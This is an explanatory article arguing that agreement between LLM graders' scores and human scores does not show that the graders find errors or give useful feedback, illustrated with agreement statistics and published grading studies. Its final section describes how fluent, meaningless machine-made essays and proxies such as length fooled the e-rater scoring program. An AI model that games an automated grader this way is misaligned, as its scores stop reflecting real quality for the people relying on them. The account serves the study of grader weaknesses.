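# Why agreement with human scores does not show that a language-model grader detects errors or gives actionable feedback

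## The three things a grader can produce: a score, a list of errors and advice

An LLM grader is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, prompted or trained to score a piece of work, often with comments. The work can be a school essay, an exam answer, a mathematical proof or a computer program. When the work is another language model's output, researchers usually call the grader a judge. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes the judge's task as evaluating that output for properties such as correctness, relevance and coherence, typically against criteria or a rubric.

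Much of the interest in LLM graders comes from the cost of human ones. A single long-form exam in a large course takes hundreds of grader-hours, according to *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh, 2026), and qualified graders are scarce. Before a university or a software company hands the job to a model, it wants evidence that the model does it properly. Usually, people and the model score the same sample of work, and someone calculates how closely the model's scores match the human ones, which are called reference scores. A close match is evidence about the model's scores, but it is much less clear that it is evidence about the comments that most LLM graders also return.

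### What goes in and what comes out

In the fullest set-up, the grader receives the task, a rubric, a model answer and the student's work. A rubric lists the criteria for scoring open answers, with rules and illustrations that explain how to apply them. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, supplied all four in a proof-based undergraduate course. Two copies of OpenAI's o3-mini each chose rubric items and wrote feedback, and a third copy picked the better result. The three commercial models that Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026) examined in *Beyond Score Accuracy* had received only the question, the student's response and the instructor's ideal answer.

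Some studies give the grader more information. *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a grader that also received the student's answers to earlier questions, so that the student would not lose marks twice for one misunderstanding. Its prompt included instructions to start from full marks, give generous partial credit and accept valid methods that differed from the lecturer's.

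The rubric determines whether a score is holistic or analytic. The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* defines holistic scoring as judging the performance as a whole. In analytic scoring, the grader judges each important dimension separately and then combines the marks. Analytic marks carry more information, at least in principle. A reader who sees a low mark for reasoning and a high one for terminology knows to look at the reasoning, but not which step went wrong.

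The models in the study by Zhao and colleagues returned marks on four dimensions, a total out of ten and a written comment. This format looks very like an expert's analytic marking, but researchers have to test whether the separate marks carry separate information.

### One answer, three outputs

Suppose a science test asks why the Moon has phases, for four marks. The rubric gives one mark for each of these points: the Sun always lights half of the Moon; the Moon orbits the Earth about once a month; the share of the lit half that we can see changes as it does so; and one named phase in its correct position. A student writes:

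> The Moon goes round the Earth about once a month. As it moves, the Earth's shadow covers more or less of it, so its shape seems to change. When the Moon is on the opposite side of the Earth from the Sun, we see a full moon.

The score is 2 out of 4, for the orbit and the full moon.

The list of errors has two entries. The student blames the Earth's shadow for the phases, but that shadow causes lunar eclipses. The student also never mentions that the Sun always lights half of the Moon.

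Unlike a score or a list of errors, advice concerns the next attempt. A teacher might write: "Draw the Sun, the Earth and the Moon at new moon and at full moon, and shade the dark half of the Moon each time. Then rewrite your second sentence without the shadow. Your last sentence should make you doubt the shadow explanation, since a full moon is where the shadow would fall." A student can carry that out. "Explain in more detail why the shape changes" would fit a score of 2 equally well, but a student who followed it might write three more sentences about the shadow.

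Written comments often combine errors and advice with other things. Zhao and colleagues sorted comments by whether they gave praise, pointed out missing content, identified a misconception or suggested an improvement, and one comment could do several of these. Missing content and misconceptions both belong on a list of errors, but the student corrects them differently, in this case by adding the missing sentence about sunlight and abandoning the belief about the shadow.

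A case from the astronomy course shows that a grader's score may not reflect every error it lists. A student had correctly calculated the moments of three distributions (averages of a quantity raised to successive powers). The LLM grader gave 0.5 out of 1 and listed two errors: the student had given no derivation, and had labelled plain moments as "variance" and "skew", which are different quantities. It deducted half a point for the missing derivation and nothing for the mislabelling, so nobody could infer the mislabelling from the score. The feedback then sketched the derivation the student should have given.

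To judge a grader's list of errors, researchers need a list that experts have made, and two numbers then describe the comparison. Recall is the share of the experts' errors that the grader names. Precision is the share of the errors named by the grader that are real. Say the LLM grader finds three faults in the answer about the Moon: it objects to the shadow, it calls "about once a month" inaccurate, and it claims that the full moon is in the wrong place. Only the objection to the shadow is right. Recall is one half, because the grader found one of the two real errors, and precision is one third. A grader can push recall up by objecting to nearly everything, at the expense of precision, which is why one number without the other is of little use. (Testing specialists also use "precision" for something else, the consistency of scores over repeated measurement. In work on error detection it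 has only the meaning given here.)

### Who needs which output

Educators divide assessment by purpose. Summative assessment certifies or reports what someone has learned, typically at the end of a unit or course. Formative assessment informs teaching and learning while they are still going on. In *Assessment to Inform Teaching and Learning*, Brookhart and DePascale (2025) adopt a definition by the education researchers Paul Black and Dylan Wiliam, under which classroom practice is formative to the extent that teachers, learners or their peers use evidence of achievement to make better decisions about what to do next. The same grader's marks on the same essay can therefore serve either purpose, depending on how they are used.

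An examiner who has to rank candidates or decide who passes needs only the score, provided it is accurate enough. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) calls for a model's points to be close to the human reference score on each response and, separately, for the model to usually keep students in the right order. It also calls for each score to be traceable to explicit rubric criteria, which goes beyond accuracy.

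A teacher planning next week's lesson needs the list of errors. If half the class believes the shadow explanation, the teacher can't learn that from an average score of 2.3 out of 4.

Brookhart and DePascale describe formative assessment as a loop of three questions for the student: where am I going, where am I now, and how will I get there? A score gives a rough answer to the second question, a list of errors gives a better one, and advice addresses the third. Brookhart and DePascale also contrast outcome feedback, which tells students only whether they were correct, with cognitive feedback, which gives them information they can think with, such as an explanation of a particular error. Cognitive feedback generally has a stronger effect on learning, although most of the studies behind that finding measured current performance rather than retention.

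Developers of language models mostly want large numbers of scores. OpenAI has offered graders that compare a model's answer with a reference answer and return a grade between 0 and 1. The grades are used in evaluations and in reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model by rewarding answers with higher grades. OpenAI is withdrawing the product. A grade like this may be enough for choosing between two models, but a developer who wants to know why one of them keeps failing needs more than a score, as the teacher does.

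Some users want one of these outputs and switch off another. *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (Tushara, 2026) describes how Ghazali Abdul Wahab, who teaches English at a secondary school, uses Markly, a tool from Singapore's education ministry that his school is piloting. Markly flags language errors in his students' drafts and suggests improvements to the content. Two weeks after finishing the first draft of one assignment, his class was on its sixth. Markly can also give grades, but Ghazali leaves that feature off because he wants students to work on the feedback and not dwell on how well they did. He grades the final work himself, without AI. A study showing that Markly's grades match teachers' grades would therefore validate a feature he doesn't use.

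Research on LLM graders also focuses more on scores than on feedback. Huang, Palermo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 studies of essay scoring and 14 of feedback in *An Early Review of Generative Language Models in Automated Writing Evaluation*. They concluded that the models can approximate human scoring and give richer feedback than older systems, but that questions of validity remain largely open.

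### From matching scores to useful comments

The reasoning that leads from a good match on scores to trust in the comments has four steps:

1. The grader's scores match human scores.
2. People arrive at their scores by finding the errors in the work.
3. So the grader finds the same errors.
4. So its comments are sound and useful.

Comparing a grader with human scores is appealing partly because those scores already exist in large numbers, while human lists of errors are rare and expensive. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) uses 141 literature reviews by graduate students, which experts had assessed on nine criteria. The experts had to score each criterion, but comments were optional, and one of the three main assessors commented only 24% of the time. The language models commented every time, and every set of their comments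 identified problems, which Wang and colleagues count as an advantage over tired and busy humans. Many of the models' comments could therefore be compared with a human score but not with a human comment.

Each step needs its own kind of evidence. For scores, that evidence is agreement statistics, which measure how closely two sets of scores match. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) treats agreement with human judgments as a central requirement for LLM judges. But agreement can't be assumed, because *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) finds that earlier results are uneven, strongest on standard public essay sets and markedly weaker on real classroom work.

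Suto and Greatorex (2006), in *A cognitive psychological exploration of the GCSE marking process*, studied how examiners mark the GCSE, the exam that pupils in England and Wales take at about sixteen. Six mathematics and six business studies examiners thought aloud while marking a small set of scripts, and Suto and Greatorex identified five strategies. Sometimes an examiner matched a short answer against the mark scheme, or scanned the page for a key detail and gave the marks on seeing it. Sometimes the examiner evaluated whether what the candidate had written was true. When a response was unexpected or wrong, the examiner scrutinised it, trying to reconstruct the candidate's reasoning and sometimes searching for particular kinds of error. The fifth strategy was to confirm that a blank space was blank. The study was small, and four of the examiners did not finish their scripts. Still, looking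 for errors was only part of what these examiners did, and much of their marking consisted of looking for things that were right.

Researchers can check directly whether a grader finds the same errors as experts by comparing the errors it names with an annotated list of those the experts marked in the work. Scores can make a grader's error detection look better or worse than it is. In the proof course, Mahinpei and colleagues had graduate assistants, undergraduate assistants and the LLM grader mark the same 30 submissions. On the quality of the solutions, the two groups of humans chose the same rubric item 87% of the time, while the model agreed with the graduate assistants only 67% of the time. Where the model and the humans disagreed, the model had often identified the mistakes correctly but graded them more harshly, so the scores alone would have understated its error detection. Mahinpei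 and colleagues conclude that designers should not treat grading and feedback as a single task. They studied one course and one model, since superseded, but a few clear cases are enough to show that a grader can identify errors correctly and still disagree with humans on scores.

Showing that feedback is useful requires another check, either rating the feedback against a list of criteria (a feedback rubric) or seeing what students do with it. This is because an accurate comment can still be useless. Human graders in the astronomy course typically wrote two or three words, such as "wrong calculation", which may be true but still leave the student to find the mistake.

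NCME defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a specific interpretation of a score for a given use. Evidence that a grader ranks essays well therefore supports using it to rank essays, but using its comments for teaching needs separate justification.

### Human graders miss errors too

All of this treats the human score as the standard, but human scores are unreliable. *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024) began partly as an attempt to collect a "gold standard" of human grades for testing automated graders. The human graders disagreed with one another, and with their own earlier grades when they graded the same work again, which led the researchers to doubt that such a standard exists. The researchers still thought it would be unconvincing to justify a low standard for automated graders by pointing to the weakness of human grading,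 and that teachers should try to improve the grading.

Human graders are inconsistent partly because they disagree about how much to deduct for the same mistake, and partly because one sees a mistake that another misses. When the graduate and undergraduate assistants in the proof course disagreed, it was often because one had missed an error. In the astronomy course, Claude 3.7 Sonnet consistently caught wrongly transposed matrices that human graders often missed. However, that comparison covered only ten students, and the human graders were senior undergraduates with their own coursework.

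Experts also do poorly at finding errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal sent its reviewers papers containing nine major errors that had been planted. The reviewers found 2.6 on average. Reviewing a medical trial is different from marking homework, but finding errors is a large part of a reviewer's job.

A reference score is the score that one person, or a few people, gave the work on one occasion. If they overlooked an error, an LLM grader that names the error and takes off a mark for it will look less accurate than one that also overlooks it.

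## What agreement with human scores measures

Researchers commonly report about half a dozen agreement statistics, each of which reduces the human and model scores to one number. A grader can look excellent on one statistic and poor on another, so it helps to compute them all on the same scores.

### Six statistics on one set of scores

Suppose a teacher and three LLM graders mark six answers to the question about the Moon, which carries four marks:

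| Answer | Teacher | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Grader A makes a few mistakes, grader B scores nearly every answer too high, and grader C gives every answer a 2. In the formulas below, $h_i$ is the human score of answer $i$, $g_i$ is the grader's score, and $n$ is the number of answers.

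Exact agreement is the share of answers on which the two scores are identical. Agreement within one point is the share on which they differ by one point or less. Grader A matches the teacher on three of six answers (50%) and comes within one point on five (83%).

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap, and signed bias is the average gap with its plus or minus sign left on:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |g_i - h_i| \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (g_i - h_i)$$

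Grader A's gaps are +2, 0, 0, +1, −1 and 0. Its MAE is therefore 4/6, or 0.67 points. Its bias is +2/6, which means it marks 0.33 points too high on average.

Pearson correlation, written $r$, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two columns rise and fall together along a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(g_i - \bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2 \sum_i (g_i - \bar g)^2}}$$

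Here $\bar h$ and $\bar g$ are the two average scores. Grader A's correlation with the teacher is 0.68. Adding a point to all its scores would not change this, so correlation does not measure how harsh or lenient a grader is.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) compares the grader's disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{D}{D_{\text{chance}}}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (g_i - h_i)^2, \qquad D_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \sum_k (g_i - h_k)^2$$

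$D$ is the average squared gap between the two scores of the same answer. $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the average squared gap over all pairings of a grader's score with a human score, including pairings from different answers. It is the value of $D$ expected if someone shuffled the grader's scores at random among the answers. Because the gaps are squared, one miss of two points counts as much as four misses of one point. Grader A's average squared gap is 1, and after shuffling it would be 2.67 on average, so the QWK is 1 − 1/2.67, or 0.63. A QWK of 1 means the scores are identical, and 0 means they agree no better than shuffled scores would. Papers usually write the formula with a table of counts and a weight for each size of gap, which gives the same result.

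| Statistic | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| Within one point | 83% | 67% | 67% |
| MAE | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Bias | +0.33 | +1.33 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.68 | 0.82 | undefined |
| QWK | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0 |

Of the three graders, B has the highest correlation with the human scores, although it gives 3 out of 4 to an answer that deserves 0. Grader C has the smallest bias, but it could have produced its scores without reading the answers.

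These formulas use only scores. Every figure in grader A's column would stay the same if someone replaced all of its comments with comments on a geography essay, or if grader A had arrived at its 2 for answer 3 by crediting the wrong two points.

### How a good figure can mislead

Adding easy cases improves all of these figures. Suppose six more students hand in blank pages, and the teacher and grader A both give them 0. Grader A's QWK rises from 0.63 to 0.86, its correlation from 0.68 to 0.87 and its agreement within one point from 83% to 92%, even though it marks the original six answers no better than before.

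Agreement within one point is easier to reach on a shorter scale. In November 2026 CoGrader, a company that sells an AI essay grader, announced that its grader had come within one point of the official score on 98.3% of 1,764 responses to STAAR, the Texas state tests. The figures are the company's own, from the press release *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (2026) in EdTech Chronicle. Texas marks short responses out of one or two points and extended responses out of five. CoGrader reported 99.7% agreement on short responses and 96.0% on extended ones, which implies that about three in five responses were short. The 99.7% is not evidence of accurate grading, because a program that gave every response a 1 on a scale from 0 to 2 would always be within one point. The 96.0% is stronger evidence, because a constant guess of 2 on the extended responses would be within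 one point of only three of the six possible scores. How often that guess would succeed depends on how many responses scored 1, 2 or 3.

CoGrader's exact agreement is better evidence. Its grader matched the official score on 80.4% of responses, and the company puts exact agreement between two trained Texas raters at 63% to 75%. But the responses came from the state's released scoring guides and rater-training material, which probably contain fairly clear examples of each score. The grader also marks using examples from the scoring guides, so a fair test has to exclude the test responses from those examples.

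Comparing a grader with a constant guess is useful on longer scales too. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) collected 385 solutions that language models had written to problems from the 2025 International and USA Mathematical Olympiads. The solutions came from MathArena, which tests models on recent contests and has human judges score the proofs from 0 to 7. The researchers discarded most of the solutions that had scored zero because there were so many. Even then, always predicting the most common score would be within one point of the judges' score 56% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had to analyse each proof, find its errors and score it in a single response, was within one point 31.7% of the time.

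The grader's scores had a correlation of 0.665 with the judges' scores, but their mean absolute error was 2.32 points. The judges' own scores lay only 1.87 points from their mean on average, so giving every proof that mean score would have produced a smaller error. The error came mostly from scoring weak and half-finished proofs too high. Mahdavi and colleagues note that the same grader would do well if it only had to separate correct proofs from the rest, and they raised its agreement with the judges by supplying reference solutions and having it write a rubric for each problem. The grader also did better on their second set, 90 solutions to problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. It came within one point of the judges' score half of the time, compared with 31% for giving every solution the same score.

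QWK exposes a constant guess, since it gives grader C a zero. But it can also be misleadingly low. If 95 students out of 100 deserve full marks and a grader gives full marks to all 100, exact agreement is 95% and QWK is 0. In a class where nearly everyone does well, a low QWK may therefore reflect the lack of variation in scores more than the quality of the grader. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that no single statistic is reliable enough, and they report eight.

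### Agreement on averages and on single proofs

Some of the highest published correlations compare averages. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes ProofAutoGrader, which Google built on Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark olympiad proofs. It receives the problem, the proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines. Human experts and ProofAutoGrader both marked 14 models' proofs for 30 basic and 30 advanced problems. The correlation between the models' average marks from the experts and from ProofAutoGrader was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones.

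Each of those correlations is calculated from 14 pairs of average scores, one pair for each model, and each average covers 30 proofs. Averaging removes most of the grader's random error. If its errors on single proofs were independent and typically about 2 points, the error in an average of 30 would be about 2/√30, or 0.37 points. The experts' averages on the basic problems ranged from 0.8 points out of 7 for the weakest model to 6.2 for the strongest, so errors of that size would barely change the models' ranking. A constant bias would not lower the correlation. When Luong and colleagues repeated the comparison on the advanced problems with 170 of Google's internal systems, the correlation was 0.87.

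The researchers also published a confusion matrix for all 840 proofs, which counts how often each expert rating coincided with each grader rating. The most common confusion was between "incorrect" and "partial". The guidelines give these 0 and 1 points out of 7, so confusing them barely changes an average, but it can determine whether a student learns that part of the proof was worth keeping. The researchers also found proofs in which the grader had missed a high-level logical error, and correct proofs that it had marked down for taking an unusual route. They recommend ProofAutoGrader for comparing models, and human checking wherever an individual grade has to be right.

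A separate test in the same paper scores models on single proofs. Each model sorted 1,000 proofs into four categories of roughly equal size, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 44.3%, and the most accurate model, OpenAI's o3, on 54.0%. The task was also harder because the models had no reference solutions or guidelines this time, so averaging explains only part of the gap between these figures and 0.96.

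### When the statistics disagree

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors, each chosen to make the proof lose particular points under the mark scheme. Two experts scored the resulting 48 proofs from 0 to 7. Fourteen LLM graders then marked them twice, once with the mark scheme and a reference solution and once with neither.

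Without the mark schemes, the average correlation with the experts fell from 0.50 to 0.39, and the average quadratic weighted kappa fell from 0.41 to 0.33. The mean absolute error barely changed, from 1.99 points with the mark schemes to 2.00 without them. A researcher who recorded only the mean absolute error would have concluded that mark schemes make no difference.

The graders gave 1.48 points too many on average with the mark scheme and 0.51 too few without it. (These signs follow the paper's tables; the discussion in its appendix reverses them.) The mark scheme apparently helped the graders rank the proofs but also led them to score too high, and these effects cancelled out in the MAE.

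This effect was strongest for small models. Experts gave one proof 0. Without the mark scheme, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave it 0.85 on average over repeated attempts and flagged a central definition as wrong and the claims resting on it as invalid. With the mark scheme, it gave the proof 5.75, awarding points for several of those claims. Ospanov and colleagues think the model was matching the proof's general approach to the mark scheme without checking whether the steps were correct.

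They also found a real grader that resembled grader B. On a second set of proofs, in which another model had planted the errors, the scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.53 with the intended scores and a QWK of 0.12. GPT-4o ranked the proofs in roughly the right order but scored them 3.37 points too high on average.

### From one exam to the next

Agreement in one setting is a poor guide to agreement in another. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The researchers tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the assignments, then tested the best prompt for each model on the rest. The highest QWK for any model or combination of models was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan. No model or prompt was best at all three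 universities.

All three models compressed their marks towards the low 60s on a scale of 100. Where human marks differed by 10 points, the models' marks typically differed by 2.5 to 3. The average of the three models' marks was 11.6 points too high for work that humans had marked below 50, and 11.9 points too low for work that had earned a First, the top class (70 or above). Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the bias, the average difference between model and human marks, which was between −0.8 and −4.2 points for every model at every university. The bias therefore does not show how large the errors were for the best and worst students.

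The models were less accurate at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge on work of the same grade, which explains most of the difference in MAE between the two universities. The researchers could not tell whether the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking was responsible. Only about an eighth of the difference arose because Manchester Metropolitan had more students with very high or very low grades.

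Relying on the consensus of several models did not help much either, because they made the same mistakes. The models agreed with one another most closely at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers.

The researchers then tried to correct this compression by rescaling each model's marks to match the average and spread of human marks. This raised Claude's QWK from 0.393 to 0.491, but its MAE worsened from 7.39 to 7.58 points. Claude did not regrade any assignments, so a developer who tunes a grader for QWK can report progress that comes entirely from rescaling.

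Even the direction of the bias varies between studies. These models marked too low on average, but Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports on research in which AI tools typically marked higher than humans.

Some studies find much closer agreement. Habibullah and colleagues had LLM graders mark 570 students' computer-vision exams. Two people had also marked each exam independently, and their scores differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. The scores from the best LLM grader, Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the average of the two human scores by 1.64 points.

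As the researchers point out, this comparison favours the machine, because averaging two people's marks cancels some of their errors. Roughly, if all human graders make independent errors of the same typical size, two of them will differ by √2, or 1.41, times that size, while a third will differ from the average of the first two by only √1.5, or 1.22, times that size. On this exam, a third human should therefore have come within about 2.26 points of the average, even if they were no more accurate than the other two.

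Gemini's 1.64 is also lower than that figure. Habibullah and colleagues also ran a fairer test, which measured the model's distance from each human separately and subtracted the distance between the humans. Gemini was 0.54 points closer to the humans than they were to each other. GPT-5.5, whose MAE of 2.43 was also below 2.61, did only about as well as a human grader on this test.

These results depended heavily on the prompt. The researchers added a three-sentence preamble telling the grader to be harsh, to award the minimum defensible score and to "never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly". An instructor might easily write something similar. With it, 14 of 17 open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, had an MAE of 8 points or more, and three of those 14 gave nearly every student zero. GPT-5.5 and the larger Gemini models became harsher but remained usable.

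In some of these runs, the scores did not match the comments. The researchers read the output of two models that had given many zeros. For 20% of the zeros from one model and 43% from the other, the rationale listed partial credit the student had earned, which made the comments more informative than the score.

On a second exam, in machine learning, the same preamble made ten of the 17 models worse and seven better. The seven had been marking too generously, so the added harshness cancelled part of their error. A model's accuracy on the first exam with an ordinary prompt did not predict its accuracy on the second (rank correlation −0.07). After further training on about 3,900 human-marked examples from the two exams, five small open models agreed with the human graders at least as closely as those graders agreed with each other, and the preamble barely affected them. But both exams came from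 one university, so it is unclear how well such training would carry over to exams from another.

### What close agreement does establish

Close agreement is most informative when it is measured on single pieces of work, on a scale long enough to make agreement difficult, and is well above what a constant guess would achieve. It then shows that the grader's score predicts well what those human markers would give to similar work, as long as nobody changes the model or the prompt. A university could add such a grader to its pool of markers without making the marks less consistent, and on the computer-vision exam the best one would have made them more consistent. Habibullah and colleagues call this more reliable rather than more correct, because the human graders were their only standard. Whether a reliable score is good enough for a particular use is a question of validity.

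Agreement on averages supports the narrower conclusion that a developer can use ProofAutoGrader to tell which of two models writes better proofs, provided the difference between them is not too small.

Close agreement is also some evidence that the grader finds errors, because a grader that could not tell good work from bad would not match human scores for long. That evidence is weaker when other features of the work also predict the score. In the psychology assignments, length and vocabulary predicted both the human marks and the models' marks. A simple formula based on such surface features and the name of the university accounted for 11% of the variation in human marks, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.33. At Manchester Metropolitan, the three models' rank correlations with the human markers ranged from 0.34 to 0.43. The formula came close to the lower end of that range without assessing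 the work's content, although the figures are not strictly comparable because the formula covered all three universities and the researchers fitted it to the marks it was predicting. The same features accounted for 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks, so the models seem to have relied on them more than the human markers did.

Proofs with planted errors offer fewer such clues. In the study by Ospanov and colleagues, every candidate proof began as a correct solution, and the errors that the researchers added account for most of the difference between a 2 and a 6. To match the experts' scores, a grader would probably have had to notice at least some of those errors. The two experts agreed at a QWK of 0.76, and none of the models reached 0.70.

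## How a score can match when the errors are missed

Many graders start from full marks and deduct something for each fault they find. If $F$ is full marks, $L$ is the grader's list of faults and $w_j$ is the deduction for fault $j$, then

$$\text{score} = F - \sum_{j \in L} w_j$$

The list of errors and the deduction for each determine the score, but nobody can reliably work out the list from the score, except at full marks, where the list is empty.

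Suppose a teacher and an LLM grader both mark an answer out of 10:

| | Teacher | LLM grader |
|---|---|---|
| Error A | −2 | missed |
| Error B | −1 | −1 |
| Error C | −1 | missed |
| "Error" D, which is not in the answer | | −1 |
| Answer too short | | −2 |
| Score | 6 | 6 |

The scores agree exactly, but the LLM grader found only one of the three real errors (recall 1/3), and only one of its three objections is right (precision 1/3). If the objection that the answer is too short is treated as a matter of style and left out, precision is 1/2. A student who follows the grader's comments will correct B, look for a mistake that isn't there and write more, but will leave A, the most serious error, in the answer.

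A model can match a human's score while missing the errors the human found, because many different sets of errors lead to the same score. On a rubric with ten criteria worth one point each, a student can lose four points in 210 ways, and two graders can both give a 6 without identifying any of the same faults. With 40 such criteria, there are about 848 million ways to lose ten points. A pass-or-fail verdict contains even less information than a score, so a model can easily reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons.

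This arithmetic shows only that such matches are possible. For a grader to match human scores regularly while missing errors, its unjustified deductions must total about as much as the deductions it failed to make. That can happen because mistakes in opposite directions cancel, or because the grader reacts to something that usually accompanies the errors, such as a short response.

### Criterion marks that cancel in the total

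*Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026) compares human and model marks on both totals and single criteria. In an exam, first-year students drew UML class diagrams of a software system for an electricity supplier, showing the system's parts and the relationships between them. Teaching assistants marked 92 diagrams on 40 criteria, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 point for each, and six open models marked the same diagrams. The best model, GLM 4.7, gave totals that correlated at 0.798 with the assistants' totals and differed from them by an average of 3.22 points out of 40. Its accuracy on single criteria was 88.56%.

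The paper gives no formula for accuracy. If accuracy means the share of criterion marks identical to the assistant's, then 11.44% of 40 marks, or about 4.6 per diagram, differed. If it means one minus the average gap, the gaps add up to about 4.6 points per diagram. No gap can exceed one point, so at least 4.6 marks per diagram must have differed in that case too.

The researchers describe a "compensation effect", in which mistakes on single criteria cancel in the total. For GLM 4.7, this effect seems to have been modest, judging by their figures. The gaps on single criteria added up to at most 4.6 points per diagram, and the totals still differed by 3.2 points, so at most about 30% cancelled. If the model had made independent one-point mistakes that were equally likely to be harsh or lenient, its totals would have been off by only about 1.7 points. Instead, it tended to be too harsh, by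 about 1.8 points per diagram. The correlation does not reflect this tendency, which is one reason why 0.798 overstates how closely the totals agree.

Gemma3-27b shows more clearly how scoring errors can cancel out. Its scores averaged only 0.007 points per criterion below the assistants' scores, or about 0.3 points per diagram. But it consistently scored several difficult criteria too high, and its accuracy on one of them was 46.7%. Since its overall bias was almost zero, it must have scored too low elsewhere.

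The models also made more mistakes on some kinds of criteria than on others. Accuracy was 97.5% on whether a class such as "Charging Station" was in the diagram, 84.7% on the associations between classes, and 82.7% on multiplicities, which specify how many objects can take part in a relationship. It was lowest, at 55% to 60%, on three criteria about the "Maintenance Operator", which the exam question introduced near its end. These figures appear to pool all six models. Mistakes on three of 40 criteria have little effect on a total score, but they would often have misled a student who used the marks to check that part of the diagram.

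Some of the differences may not be due to errors by the models. The assistants divided the diagrams among themselves, so we can't tell from the study how often two of them would have disagreed. They also looked at pictures, while the models received a text description that a program had extracted from the drawing files. The program could not link free-standing notes to the relationships they described. The researchers recommend using the models' total scores to track performance broadly and having people check the feedback on individual criteria.

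*Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026) found a similar contrast between totals and items. A physician, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro assessed transcripts of 12 medical students talking to an actor playing a patient with chest pain. Of the 55 checklist items on taking the patient's history, the physician ticked 36 on average and the models ticked 35 and 36. Of the 19 items on presenting the diagnosis and the plan, the physician ticked 13 on average and each model ticked 14.

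Nolan and Burke measured agreement on single items with Cohen's kappa, which is the same as QWK for yes-or-no items. Each model's kappa with the physician was 0.89 on the history items but only 0.62 to 0.64 on the presentation items. Together with the average scores, these values imply that, for each student, a model and the physician disagreed on just under three of the 55 history items (5%) and about three of the 19 presentation items (15%). The rate of disagreement was roughly three times as high on the presentation items, but the models' average scores were still within about one point of the physician's.

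The similar averages also hid differences in individual students' scores. For the presentation, the intraclass correlation between ChatGPT's scores and the physician's was 0.61. It would have been 1 if the two scores had matched for every student. Because there were only 12 students, the confidence interval was wide, from 0.13 to 0.86.

Both models also wrote feedback, which Nolan and Burke report was accurate and useful. One person and three language models, including the two that wrote the feedback, reviewed it. Nolan and Burke asked them to compare the two models' feedback, so the favourable result does not show that the comments were correct on the items where the models and the physician disagreed.

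### Length, fluency and keywords

A grader can also match human scores by relying on a proxy, a measurable feature that tends to go with quality. Perelman (2020) recounts in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that Ellis Page, who developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s, openly distinguished the quality he cared about, such as good word choice, from a feature a computer could count, such as the share of uncommon words. Perelman compares proxies to a house full of books, whose owner is probably well read but may have bought the books by the foot.

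E-rater, a scoring program from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), worked largely by adding up weighted proxies such as the rarity and length of the words and the number and length of the paragraphs. Its developers had chosen the weights to reproduce human scores as closely as possible, so good agreement was to be expected. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *erater essay scorer gets test run with gmat* (1999) reported on its use in the GMAT, the business-school admission test. A person and e-rater each scored every essay from 1 to 6, and a third reader stepped in if the scores differed by more than one point. No third reader was needed in 97% of cases, about the same as when two people had scored each essay.

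ETS also investigated how its program could fail. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, looked for ways it might misjudge essays if it were the only scorer in an important exam, and repetition was one of them. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014), in a chapter also called *Stumping e-rater*, report that later versions flagged repetitive essays and sent them directly to human raters.

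In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator, a program that turns one to three keywords into a fluent but meaningless essay. One essay contains the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Perelman submitted 38 such essays to an ETS practice site for the GRE, the graduate-school admission test. E-rater gave them all at least 4 out of 6, and 16 received a 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, close to the site's limit of 1,000.

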